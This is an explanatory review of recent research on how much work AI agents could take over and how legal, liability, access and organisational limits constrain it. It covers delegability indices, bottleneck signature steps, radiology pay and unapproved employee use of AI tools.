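Where the models disagreed, Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño used the lower level. They weighted the tasks by importance and frequency, and the occupations by employment in 146 countries. They found that 35.2% of the world's working time goes to tasks that are at least partly delegable (level 2 or 3), and 2.5% to tasks that are fully delegable (level 3). The larger figure includes all the time spent on any task that an agent could do a substantial part of. When they instead used the models' estimates of how much of each task's time an agent could take over, they got 29.5%.

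The models also marked up to four barriers for each task. A task has a physical barrier if somebody has to be present or handle objects, and an accountability barrier if law, a licence or liability requires a person to perform it or sign off on it. It has a trust barrier if it depends on personal trust, care or persuasion, and an access barrier if it depends on systems, data or places an agent would not normally reach.

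Physical barriers are the main kind in manual work. In the four groups of office occupations, access is the most common barrier and applies to between 64.2% of task weight (professionals) and 74.0% (managers). Accountability applies to 44.8% of task weight among professionals and 10.8% in clerical work. That difference is plausible, since professionals such as doctors, auditors and lawyers need a licence, while payroll clerks rarely do.

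Clerical work also has the largest fully delegable share, which Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño attribute to its few accountability and trust barriers. Their rubric makes that explanation hard to defend, because it told the models to ignore legal limits when choosing a level, since the barriers would record those limits separately. If the models followed this instruction, no signature requirement can have kept a task below level 3. Otherwise, the levels already include an unknown number of legal limits.

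Level 3 also assumes that the agent already has access, so a task can count as fully delegable even if no company would let an agent into the system the task requires. The 2.5% therefore estimates what agents could finish if nobody restricted their access, and real restrictions would lower it further. The access barrier covers both places and systems, so it doesn't distinguish a missing login from a locked building.

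The barriers overlap, so adding up their shares would count some work more than once. Among professionals, the shares of task weight with an access barrier and with an accountability barrier sum to 109%, so at least 9% has both, and up to 44.8% could. The share with only an accountability barrier could be anywhere from zero to 35.8%. Abolishing every licence and signature requirement might therefore open anywhere from almost none to about a third of professionals' work to automation.

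The headline figures also depend on the model that rates the tasks and the prompt it is given. Sonnet alone rates 35.3% of work as at least partly delegable, while Haiku alone rates 51.4% that way. With a standard prompt that describes the model as a coding agent with tools, Sonnet's share on a sample of 1,500 tasks rose from 37.6% to 56.8%. Both models come from the same developer, so they may make the same mistakes.

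A group led by Jiménez Londoño rated 300 of the tasks without seeing the models' answers. It broadly agreed with the models on which tasks were more delegable, but it put 50 tasks at level 3, and the models had put 42 of those at level 2. The disagreement was almost entirely about whether a person still needs to check the result. A slightly more lenient standard for skipping that check could raise the 2.5% considerably.

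### A veto written into the formula

Gao and Huang (2026), in *Bounded by Risk, Not Capability*, tried to include the consequences of errors directly. For their Tech-Risk model, four openly available language models rated 2,087 work activities, such as examining a crime scene for evidence, giving each a technical score from 0 to 3 and a risk score from 1 to 5. A fixed formula turned the two scores into an automation index between 0 and 1, meant as the probability that AI will fully take over the activity within one to three years.

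| Worst likely result of an error | Index if a language model can do the activity by itself | Index if it needs tools such as web search |
|---|---|---|
| Typos or a wrong internal email | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| A lost client or a moderate financial loss | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Legal action, a reputation crisis or a major safety incident | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Danger to life, loss of a licence or bankruptcy | 0 | 0 |

Each task gets the score of its least automatable activity. If an agent could do four of a task's five activities perfectly but the fifth could kill someone, the whole task scores zero. An occupation's score is the average of its tasks' scores, weighted by importance. Only 41 of 923 occupations scored 0.6 or more, and 474 scored below 0.3. Gao and Huang conclude that physical and liability risks protect most occupations from full automation.

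The formula produces much of this result by itself. If AI can draft a contract without help but a mistake could lead to a lawsuit, the contract scores 0.3 because Gao and Huang set the cap at 0.3. They also tested a scenario in which businesses tolerate more risk, where the same contract scores 0.7, and one with strict regulation, where it scores 0. The ranking of occupations hardly changed between the scenarios, so it is a reasonable guide to which jobs are most exposed. But the stable ranking doesn't help establish how much work liability holds back, because that amount changes with the cap. Gao and Huang acknowledge that they hard-coded the vetoes and that nobody has yet calibrated the caps against insurance or settlement data.

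A low score can also have several causes. Dishwashers and oral surgeons both score zero, but liability isn't why software can't wash dishes. The instructions to the models made these causes harder to separate by assigning the lowest technical score to "critical moral and legal final decisions" and a low one to work that would require new connections to older systems. Gao and Huang meant to avoid penalising the same risk twice, but a final legal decision loses points for both technical feasibility and risk.

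The veto is also a poor description of how regulators behave. An error by an insulin pump or a robotaxi can kill, so the formula would set both to zero however well they worked. Regulators allowed both after seeing evidence about their safety. A researcher testing for a veto would need to compare activities that AI does equally well but that differ in the harm an error could cause. If companies automated the riskier activities less often, the difference would be an estimate of how far risk holds them back.

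Gao and Huang had 31 experts score 100 of the activities. Experts in management, law and related fields gave an average risk score of 2.86 to the activities on which the language models disagreed most, compared with the models' 2.51. This suggests that the people who approve AI projects see more danger in ambiguous cases than language models do, but the scores don't measure how many projects those people turn down.

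### Technical and feasible scores

In *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*, Dominski, Boes and Lee (2026) come closer to comparing results with and without constraints. They split 19,281 tasks into 99,157 subtasks, and models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google judged how much time AI could save on each subtask and whether AI could complete it alone. The models answered both questions twice, once for the technology alone and once allowing for cost, regulation and the readiness of a typical employer. They also judged whether people keep an advantage over AI. The final score is the average of the three ratings.

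For AI agents, the average score is 55.4 out of 100 on technical grounds and 43.6 after the constraints, a drop of 11.8 points, or about a fifth. The models answered the question about human advantage only once, so that rating is the same in both versions and the whole drop comes from the other two. The constraints therefore lower those two ratings by an average of 17.7 points (11.8 × 3 ÷ 2).

Even this larger figure leaves out some legal limits. The models were instructed to count a person as having an advantage wherever the law requires a person to do the work, such as certifying accounts. Such a requirement lowers the technical and feasible scores equally, so part of its effect doesn't appear in the gap between them.

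The gap also includes much besides limits on access. For example, a small firm may lack the money or IT staff to install an agent that no rule forbids. The models' answers had to include the main constraint in each case, so researchers could use them to divide the gap by cause. But the division would still rest on model-generated explanations of why employers hold back. The prompt also told the models to start from the technical score and work down, so the direction of the gap isn't a finding.

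In the same ratings, constraints removed a smaller share of the technical score for each newer kind of AI: 32% for the machine learning that preceded chatbots, 29% for chatbots, 25% for models that reason step by step and 21% for agents. If the ratings are right, constraints matter relatively less as AI improves, perhaps because a better system more easily justifies its cost. Licence requirements don't weaken in the same way, so legal limits may account for a growing share of whatever reduction remains.

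The two versions also rank tasks almost identically, with a correlation of 0.97 for agents, partly because they share a rating. But if the models had treated legal rules as blocking only a few kinds of work, the order should have changed more. They seem to have lowered scores fairly evenly across tasks.

### Tasks that need permission to enter internal systems

Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Who Counts as Exposed?*, put tasks that depend on deeper access to a company's systems in their own class. They used seven openly available models to judge whether AI could at least halve the time each task takes. A task counts as directly exposed if a general-purpose agent could do this with a browser and office software. It belongs to the deeper-access class if the agent would need additional software, closer integration, or reliable access to internal records that respects each user's permissions,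 for example to answer a customer's question from live account data.

An influential 2023 index put 41.4% of tasks either in this class or in a related one for tasks that need image capabilities. The models used by Mouchel and colleagues put between 12% and 24% there. The lower share doesn't necessarily mean that access to company systems has become easier, because the newer index also uses different models, instructions and definitions. For instance, its hypothetical agent can already use a browser and office software.

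Mouchel and colleagues show how much the number of workers in exposed occupations depends on whether these tasks count as exposed today. The table gives the number of US workers, in millions, in occupations with an exposure score above 0.5. The 2026 column uses the version of their index that they did not adjust to match observed use of Claude.

| Credit for tasks that need integration or image capabilities | 2023 index | 2026 index |
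|---|---|---|
| None | 5.5 | 13.9 |
| Half | 36.2 | 39.0 |
| Full | 74.1 | 48.7 |

In the 2026 index, the choice of how much credit to give moves 34.8 million people, about a quarter of the US workers covered, across the threshold. Mouchel and colleagues argue that no data can settle this choice, because the right amount depends on what the index is for.

This is the best available indication that access to internal systems matters on a large scale, but it can't show how much of the effect comes from companies refusing access, because the class also includes software that nobody has written yet. The class also leaves out some real limits on access. The index treats any system the worker can open in a browser as available to an agent using the worker's own login, but the NCSC advises against sharing logins this way, and a site owner such as Amazon may try to keep agents out. Legal limits also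 fall outside this class, because the instructions put regulated sign-offs that must happen in person in the no-exposure class with physical work.

### What firms report and what people use

Surveys of companies give more direct evidence of what limits their use of AI than estimates made with a language model. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority surveyed 118 UK financial firms in 2024. The firms named data protection and privacy as the largest regulatory constraint on their use of AI, followed by rules on resilience, cyber security and outside suppliers. The largest non-regulatory constraint was the safety, security and robustness of the models, followed by a shortage of skilled people.

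In the same survey, 55% of AI applications involved some automated decision-making but only 2% made decisions fully autonomously. The 2% is close to the Agent Delegability Index's 2.5% only by coincidence, because the survey counted applications that firms already had, most of which they considered of low importance, while the index estimates a share of all work. The survey also predates most of today's agents.

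In surveys of other industries, companies give less weight to regulation. In a US Census Bureau survey around the start of 2024, businesses with no plans to use AI mostly said it did not apply to what they do. In Eurostat's surveys, EU companies that have considered AI but don't use it most often cite a lack of expertise, though many also cite privacy concerns and unclear legal consequences.

These answers help rank obstacles but are poor measures of their size. A firm can call data protection its largest constraint whether it has cancelled one project or 50. Firms that want lighter regulation have a reason to complain about it. If the licence requirement has kept a clinic from ever considering letting AI prescribe, the clinic may not report the requirement at all.

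Records of actual use avoid these problems but have others. Mouchel and colleagues matched their tasks to Claude usage data and found recorded use for 7.6% of them. The data leave out tasks with little traffic and all use of other companies' models. Dominski and colleagues use a survey in which workers report whether they use generative AI in their jobs. The share who do averaged 45% across 143 occupations and ranged from 5% to 87%. A doctor who asks a chatbot about drug interactions and then writes the prescription counts as a user, so an occupation can have high use even if AI is completely banned from performing its licensed acts.

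Across 101 countries, Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño found a correlation of 0.86 between the share of work that can be delegated to AI and the use of Claude per working-age person. This correlation doesn't show how much use the limits prevent, because it would be the same if regulation halved use in every country.

### How to isolate the effect of a rule

A better method is to find a place where a rule changed and compare it with places where the rule stayed the same:

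*effect of the change = change where the rule changed − change where it did not*

Utah's waiver for Doctronic's prescription renewals has been in use since January 2026. In an invented example, the time clinic staff spend on renewals per 10,000 patients falls from 100 hours a month to 88 in Utah, and from 100 to 95 in neighbouring states. The waiver would then account for 7 of the 12 hours saved in Utah, so the old rule would have kept about 7% of the work from being automated.

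The comparison is only valid if Utah and its neighbours would otherwise have changed at the same pace. Researchers can test this by looking at renewals of ADHD drugs, which the waiver excludes. Staff time on those renewals should not have fallen faster in Utah than elsewhere. Researchers can also run the same comparison on the years before the waiver, which should show no effect. Dominski and colleagues similarly repeated their analysis of jobs for 2017 to 2022, before generative AI could have affected the results. But they compare occupations rather than states, and do not claim to have identified the effect of AI, let alone of a rule.

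Another weakness of Utah's waiver as an experiment is that it covers only a few companies. If few patients sign up, the waiver's estimated effect will be close to zero even if licensing rules keep a lot of work from being automated. A general change in the law would be more informative, especially if several states adopted it in different years, because an unrelated change in one state would then distort the estimate less.

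Companies can also respond to a rule by moving work across a border. California admitted heavy driverless trucks to its permit system in April 2026. If a developer moved a million test miles there from Texas, California would gain a million and Texas would lose a million. A comparison of the two states would then show an effect of two million miles, although the total had not changed. To avoid this mistake, researchers would need to track each company's mileage in all states.

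When a rule starts at a fixed size, researchers can compare cases just above and just below it. The cyber security standards for the North American grid, for example, set stricter requirements for control systems that could affect 1,500 megawatts or more of generation at one site. If AI had much more access at plants slightly below that size than at plants slightly above it, the requirements would be a likely cause. But a utility can divide its control systems to stay below the line, and the utilities that do this may be the most eager to use AI, which would bias the comparison.

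Regulators could produce the best evidence themselves through randomization. In Doctronic's pilot, each group of medicines moves to lighter review separately. If several groups qualify at about the same time, Utah could choose at random which moves first. Over the next few months, it could compare how much time physicians spend on each group and how many of the patients are hospitalized.

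## What happens to a job when one of its steps is closed to AI?

An index that scores tasks one at a time cannot show how a single closed step affects the work around it. Suppose an accountant spends 60 minutes on a report, 6 of them on the signature. An AI system takes over everything except the signature, which the law reserves for the accountant. The accountant can now finish ten reports in the time that one used to take. In general,

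*largest possible rise in output per worker = old time per task ÷ time the person still spends on it*

If the signature step takes 15 minutes because of careful review, output can rise only fourfold. A faster or cheaper AI system would change neither figure, because the accountant's time now limits output.

The step is likely to take longer when AI does the rest of the job. An accountant who has done the other 54 minutes of work already knows the file, but someone who signs an AI system's work has to acquire that knowledge separately or do without it. A legal practitioner interviewed for *Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) described how valuable it was to be the associate who had read every document in a case. In radiology, software that flags possible abnormalities can slow doctors down because they have to work out which flags are false, as Curtis Langlotz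 of Stanford explains in Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (2026).

Difficult cases reduce the gain further. *The Last Human Gate* (Canale, 2026) shows that if people keep 20% of cases, and those take twice the average time, they keep 40% of the work. Suppose the accountant's firm produces 100 reports, which used to take 100 hours. The 20 hardest took 40 hours, and they now take 60 because staff first have to work out what the AI system did. The other 80 now take 15 minutes each, or 20 hours in total. The firm saves only 20 hours, although the AI system prepares four-fifths of the reports.

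### Why the position of the step matters

Closing a step to AI in the middle of a workflow usually reduces the gains from AI more than closing one at the end. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, model production as a series of steps. AI can do several steps in a row, which they call a chain, and a person checks only the final output. If a person has to do a step in the middle, the chain breaks and someone also has to check the AI's output before that step.

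Suppose a job takes a person 75 minutes without AI, the step closed to AI takes 5 of those minutes, and checking the AI's work takes 10 minutes however many steps it covers. If the closed step comes last, the person spends 15 minutes on the job, so output can rise fivefold. If it comes in the middle, the person has to check the AI's work both before that step and at the end, which brings the total to 25 minutes, so output can only triple.

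The extra check has some value because, in the middle of a job, it can catch an early mistake before more work depends on it. If AI gets each step right 95% of the time, it completes three steps without an error 86% of the time, but six steps only 74% of the time.

In the model, a company may even give AI a step that people do better, because avoiding a checkpoint saves more than the company loses from lower quality. A legal limit that closes the step to AI rules this out, so the company can lose more than the time people spend on that step.

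Demirer and colleagues tested the theory on business processes whose steps practitioners had documented in order, using ratings of what AI can do and records of how people use Claude. AI was more likely to do a step when it also did the steps next to it. Among workflows with the same share of steps suited to AI, AI did less of the work when those steps were scattered. These results fit the theory, but the data don't separate steps closed to AI by law from steps that people keep for other reasons.

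### Who gains when a step becomes scarce?

Economists often model a job's tasks as separable, so that automating one simply removes some work. In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) assume instead that the qualities of the tasks multiply. Suppose a report's value is the quality of its draft times the quality of the accountant's judgement. If the draft's quality is 0.6 and the judgement's is 0.7, the report's value is 0.42, and improving the judgement by 0.1 adds 0.06. Once AI raises the draft to 0.9, the same improvement adds 0.09, so the accountant's judgement is worth more than before. The accountant also has more time for it. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that partial automation can raise workers' income, and that exposure indices overstate job losses when tasks depend on each other.

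Whether accountants as a group benefit depends on demand. If each accountant can produce four times as many reports, a firm with 40 accountants needs only ten to meet the same demand. Clients would have to order four times as many reports to keep all 40 busy. In May 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested that if AI does 90% of a job, people will do the other 10% and become far more productive. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, the economist Joshua Gans replies that lawyers in this position might just have less legal work to do.

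What happens to the job also depends on how easily an employer can separate the closed step from the rest. Garicano, Li and Wu argue in *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle* (2026) that AI narrows a job when its tasks are easy to separate, but helps the worker without narrowing the job when they are not. In a talk summarised in Markus' Academy's *Luis Garicano on AI and Messy Jobs* (2026), Garicano called this unbundling, rather than automation, the real threat to workers. A rule that reserves only a signature for a human does little to prevent unbundling, because the employer can hand everything else to software.

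A rule that closes one step of a job to AI may protect senior staff at the expense of their juniors. In Gans's model (*Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, 2026), protecting a bundle of tasks can save the top job while eliminating the less expert role that used to do the automated part. For example, an accountant would still sign the accounts, but the trainee who prepared the figures would lose that work. Catalini, Hui and Wu (*Some Simple Economics of AGI*, 2026) point out that people learn to judge such work by doing it, so fewer trainees now would mean fewer people competent to sign later.

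### Has pay risen for people who sign?

The best-known case is radiology. In 2016, the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five to ten years. Fortune reports that radiologists' average US salary was $571,000 in 2025. According to AuntMinnie's *Radiology among top specialties for pay, compensation growth*, that was the third-highest of any medical specialty, and radiology was also among the top five for pay growth. Pay for all physicians rose by about 3%.

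The models predict this for a scarce step, but radiologists were also in demand for other reasons. Issue Number One (2026), a student journalism site, reports that people over 65 use at least twice as much medical imaging as everyone else, and that more Americans are reaching that age. Emergency and primary care doctors also order scans to reduce their own legal risk, so fear of liability both creates work for radiologists and makes hospitals cautious about replacing them. A consultant quoted by AuntMinnie also cites the growth of remote work.

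A shortage of radiologists is leading hospitals to buy AI to add capacity rather than to replace the people who read scans, according to a report from the data company MedScout (described in Imaging Technology News, *MedScout Releases '27 Radiology Market Outlook*, 2026). The shortage may therefore be driving the use of AI at least as much as AI is driving up radiologists' pay.

Lifting the limit could reverse the effect on pay. Many US breast radiologists are now paid mainly by how much work they do. Wendie Berg, a specialist in the field, has suggested that combining autonomous AI with this form of payment may cause "dramatic shifts in compensation" (*Could Autonomous AI Lead to 'Dramatic Shifts in Compensation' for Breast Radiologists?*, Diagnostic Imaging, 2026). If software read the routine scans on its own, radiologists would be left with the slow, difficult ones and might earn less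 per hour unless the rates changed.

Freelancers' tasks, by contrast, are usually easy for clients to separate and seldom need a licensed signature. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (2026) cites a 2024 finding by Hui, Reshef and Zhou that employment and earnings fell for freelancers in fields more exposed to generative AI. The two cases differ in too many ways to show how much a signature requirement protects workers, but they are consistent with the idea that separable work is more vulnerable.

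### How organisations rearrange the work

An employer can redesign a job around the closed step. Gans gives the example of a hospital where radiologists read scans and advised other physicians, while separate technical staff supervised the software. When AI begins to read the scans, the hospital could give the radiologist both the consultations and the supervision, or it could keep two specialists. According to Demirer and colleagues, a broader job needs a worker with more skills, who costs more, but each division between jobs adds a handover.

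Another option is to have fewer people do the signing. If ten accountants each produce eight reports a day, and each report now needs 15 minutes of review, the 80 reports take 20 hours to review, so three accountants can sign them all. *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* (Gupta and Kumar, 2026) describes a more extreme hypothetical case, in which one reviewer catches the errors of 50 bookkeeping agents and the employer replaces the bookkeepers with a small team for exceptions. That reviewer would need to be far better at catching rare errors than people usually are. The paper's forecasts also mark down tasks that involve legal accountability by only 30%, whether the law complicates automation or forbids it.

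Employers and regulators can also redesign the process so that the closed step comes up less often. A physician prescribes an insulin pump once, and the pump then sets hundreds of doses a day. US states have done something similar without AI through standing orders, in which a physician signs one document that lets pharmacists supply the overdose-reversal drug naloxone to anyone who meets its conditions. The licensed act still takes place, but it covers a class of cases, so a 15-minute review no longer holds up each patient. But an error in the document affects every patient it covers.

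Sometimes the redesign needs less AI than expected. Canale tested three language models on reviews of 300 invented company projects, such as legal and security checks. The best model got 95% of the individual reviews right, but it got every review right on only 77% of the complete routes a project has to follow. An ordinary program got all 1,700 reviews right when it received the rules and facts in a structured form. A company that can write down its rules may therefore be able to automate much of a review with conventional software and leave people to grant exceptions. However, the test did not include putting the facts into that form, which is often most of the work.

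### Copied text and unapproved tools

Employees can also get around a limit. If a company blocks its AI agent from the payment system, a clerk can still copy the agent's figures into the payment form. This is a sensible division of labour if the clerk checks the figures first. Otherwise, the agent in effect makes the payment alone, but the company's records show that the clerk made it, and limits that apply only to the agent's account have no effect.

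Unapproved use appears to be common, although surveys define it differently. The University of Melbourne and KPMG surveyed about 48,000 people in 47 countries for a 2025 report. Almost half of employees admitted to using AI in ways that broke company policy, such as uploading sensitive information to public tools, and 57% said they had hidden their use of AI or presented its output as their own work. In a UK survey that Microsoft published the same year, 71% of employees had used consumer AI tools at work without their employer's approval. Microsoft sells approved alternatives, so it has an interest in a high figure, but people may not admit to breaking rules even in an anonymous survey.

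In a 2024 survey of about 1,000 British general practitioners by Charlotte Blease and colleagues, a fifth had used generative AI in their clinical work, and some had asked it for possible diagnoses. They had little official guidance on it at the time. The law still required the doctor to sign the prescription, but neither the patient nor the pharmacist could tell how much of the decision came from a chatbot.

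None of these surveys shows how often employees use such tools to get past a closed interface. Many probably just prefer them to what their employer provides.

### Why professionals hold back

Other professionals avoid AI even when their employer offers it. The study by Yu and colleagues draws on 16 US interviews with people who work in medicine, law, journalism and the public sector, or who study these professionals. Liability came up repeatedly. One participant asked whether the AI system, its developer, the hospital or the doctor would be liable for a mistake. Another, who noted that clinicians pay for expensive malpractice insurance, did not want instructions from an algorithm "unless they're going to take the liability away".

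Some AI vendors promise to compensate law firms for losses from a chatbot's errors, but a participant pointed out that the lawyer remains solely responsible to the client. Reputation also matters. Judges may worry that a bad decision based on AI will be used against them in an election, and one participant said using ChatGPT for legal work had become slightly shameful.

Participants also had objections that no change in liability law would remove. A defence lawyer can cross-examine an expert about a defendant's risk of reoffending but can't question a score. Doctors are used to discussing hard cases with colleagues, while many tools give a single recommendation. Software that doesn't fit into existing systems adds work for people already short of time.

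The study's participants were much more willing to use AI for low-stakes administration and, in journalism, law and the public sector, for searching large collections of documents. Doctors seldom used it to search patients' histories, though it could save them a lot of time. Attitudes improved with experience, for example after one hospital gave its clinicians a secure language model. The study included only two participants from law and six from medicine, so it is useful for identifying reasons but can't show how common each one is.

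### Will the limits hold?

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that the speed of human and organisational change will limit its effects more than its capabilities will. Even if AI speeds up drug discovery, for instance, clinical trials will still take years. Two of them had argued in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, that the use of AI in safety-critical fields lags decades behind its invention. They don't think every limit is worth keeping, and they criticise resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers.

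Catalini and colleagues expect competition to reduce human checking of AI's work. Using AI for a task keeps getting cheaper, but checking the result still takes people's time, so companies have a growing incentive to skip the check, particularly if somebody else bears the losses. They consider this dangerous and want liability rules to prevent it. Gupta and Kumar add that agents can coordinate a whole workflow, which removes one reason employers have needed people between the automated steps.

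The better AI gets at the rest of a job, the more a company gains by removing the last human step. At $120 an hour, the accountant's original report cost $120 in labour, and abolishing the 6-minute signature would have saved $12. Once AI does the rest, the 15-minute review costs $30 and is the only labour left, so a competitor that skipped it could avoid almost all of the remaining cost and undercut the firm.

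Evidence from radiology partly supports Kapoor and colleagues. According to Understanding AI's *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, a free model from 2017 could detect pneumonia more accurately than a panel of radiologists, yet regulators have cleared only a few tools to work without a physician reading the image. But radiologists do much more than detect pneumonia, so part of the delay may be due to what AI could not do. MedScout's finding that reimbursement determines which imaging tools become widely used is more direct evidence, because payment rules are separate from a tool's accuracy.

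However, slow adoption so far is weak evidence about the future. In the model of Demirer and colleagues, better AI may change little for years and then make a much longer chain of steps worthwhile, and a company then reorganises all at once. Slow change could therefore mean either that institutions are holding AI back or that AI has not yet reached that threshold.

Most of the evidence that limits erode comes from limits that users or employers set themselves. Experienced users of Claude Code turn off its approval prompts more often than beginners do, and employees ignore company policies on AI. Legal limits have been more durable. Utah's waiver for AI prescriptions covers only a few companies, and the state can withdraw it. California opened its roads to driverless heavy trucks in 2026, but only after extensive testing. How quickly a limit loosens therefore seems to depend on institutions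 where a regulator controls the interface, and on competition where a manager can change a setting.

Both camps would like checking to be easier. Kapoor and colleagues ask whether computer simulation, for example, could speed up drug testing, and Catalini and colleagues call for investment in tools and data that help people verify AI's work. If such tools let the accountant properly review and sign a report in 5 minutes instead of 15, output could rise twelvefold rather than fourfold with the limit still in place.
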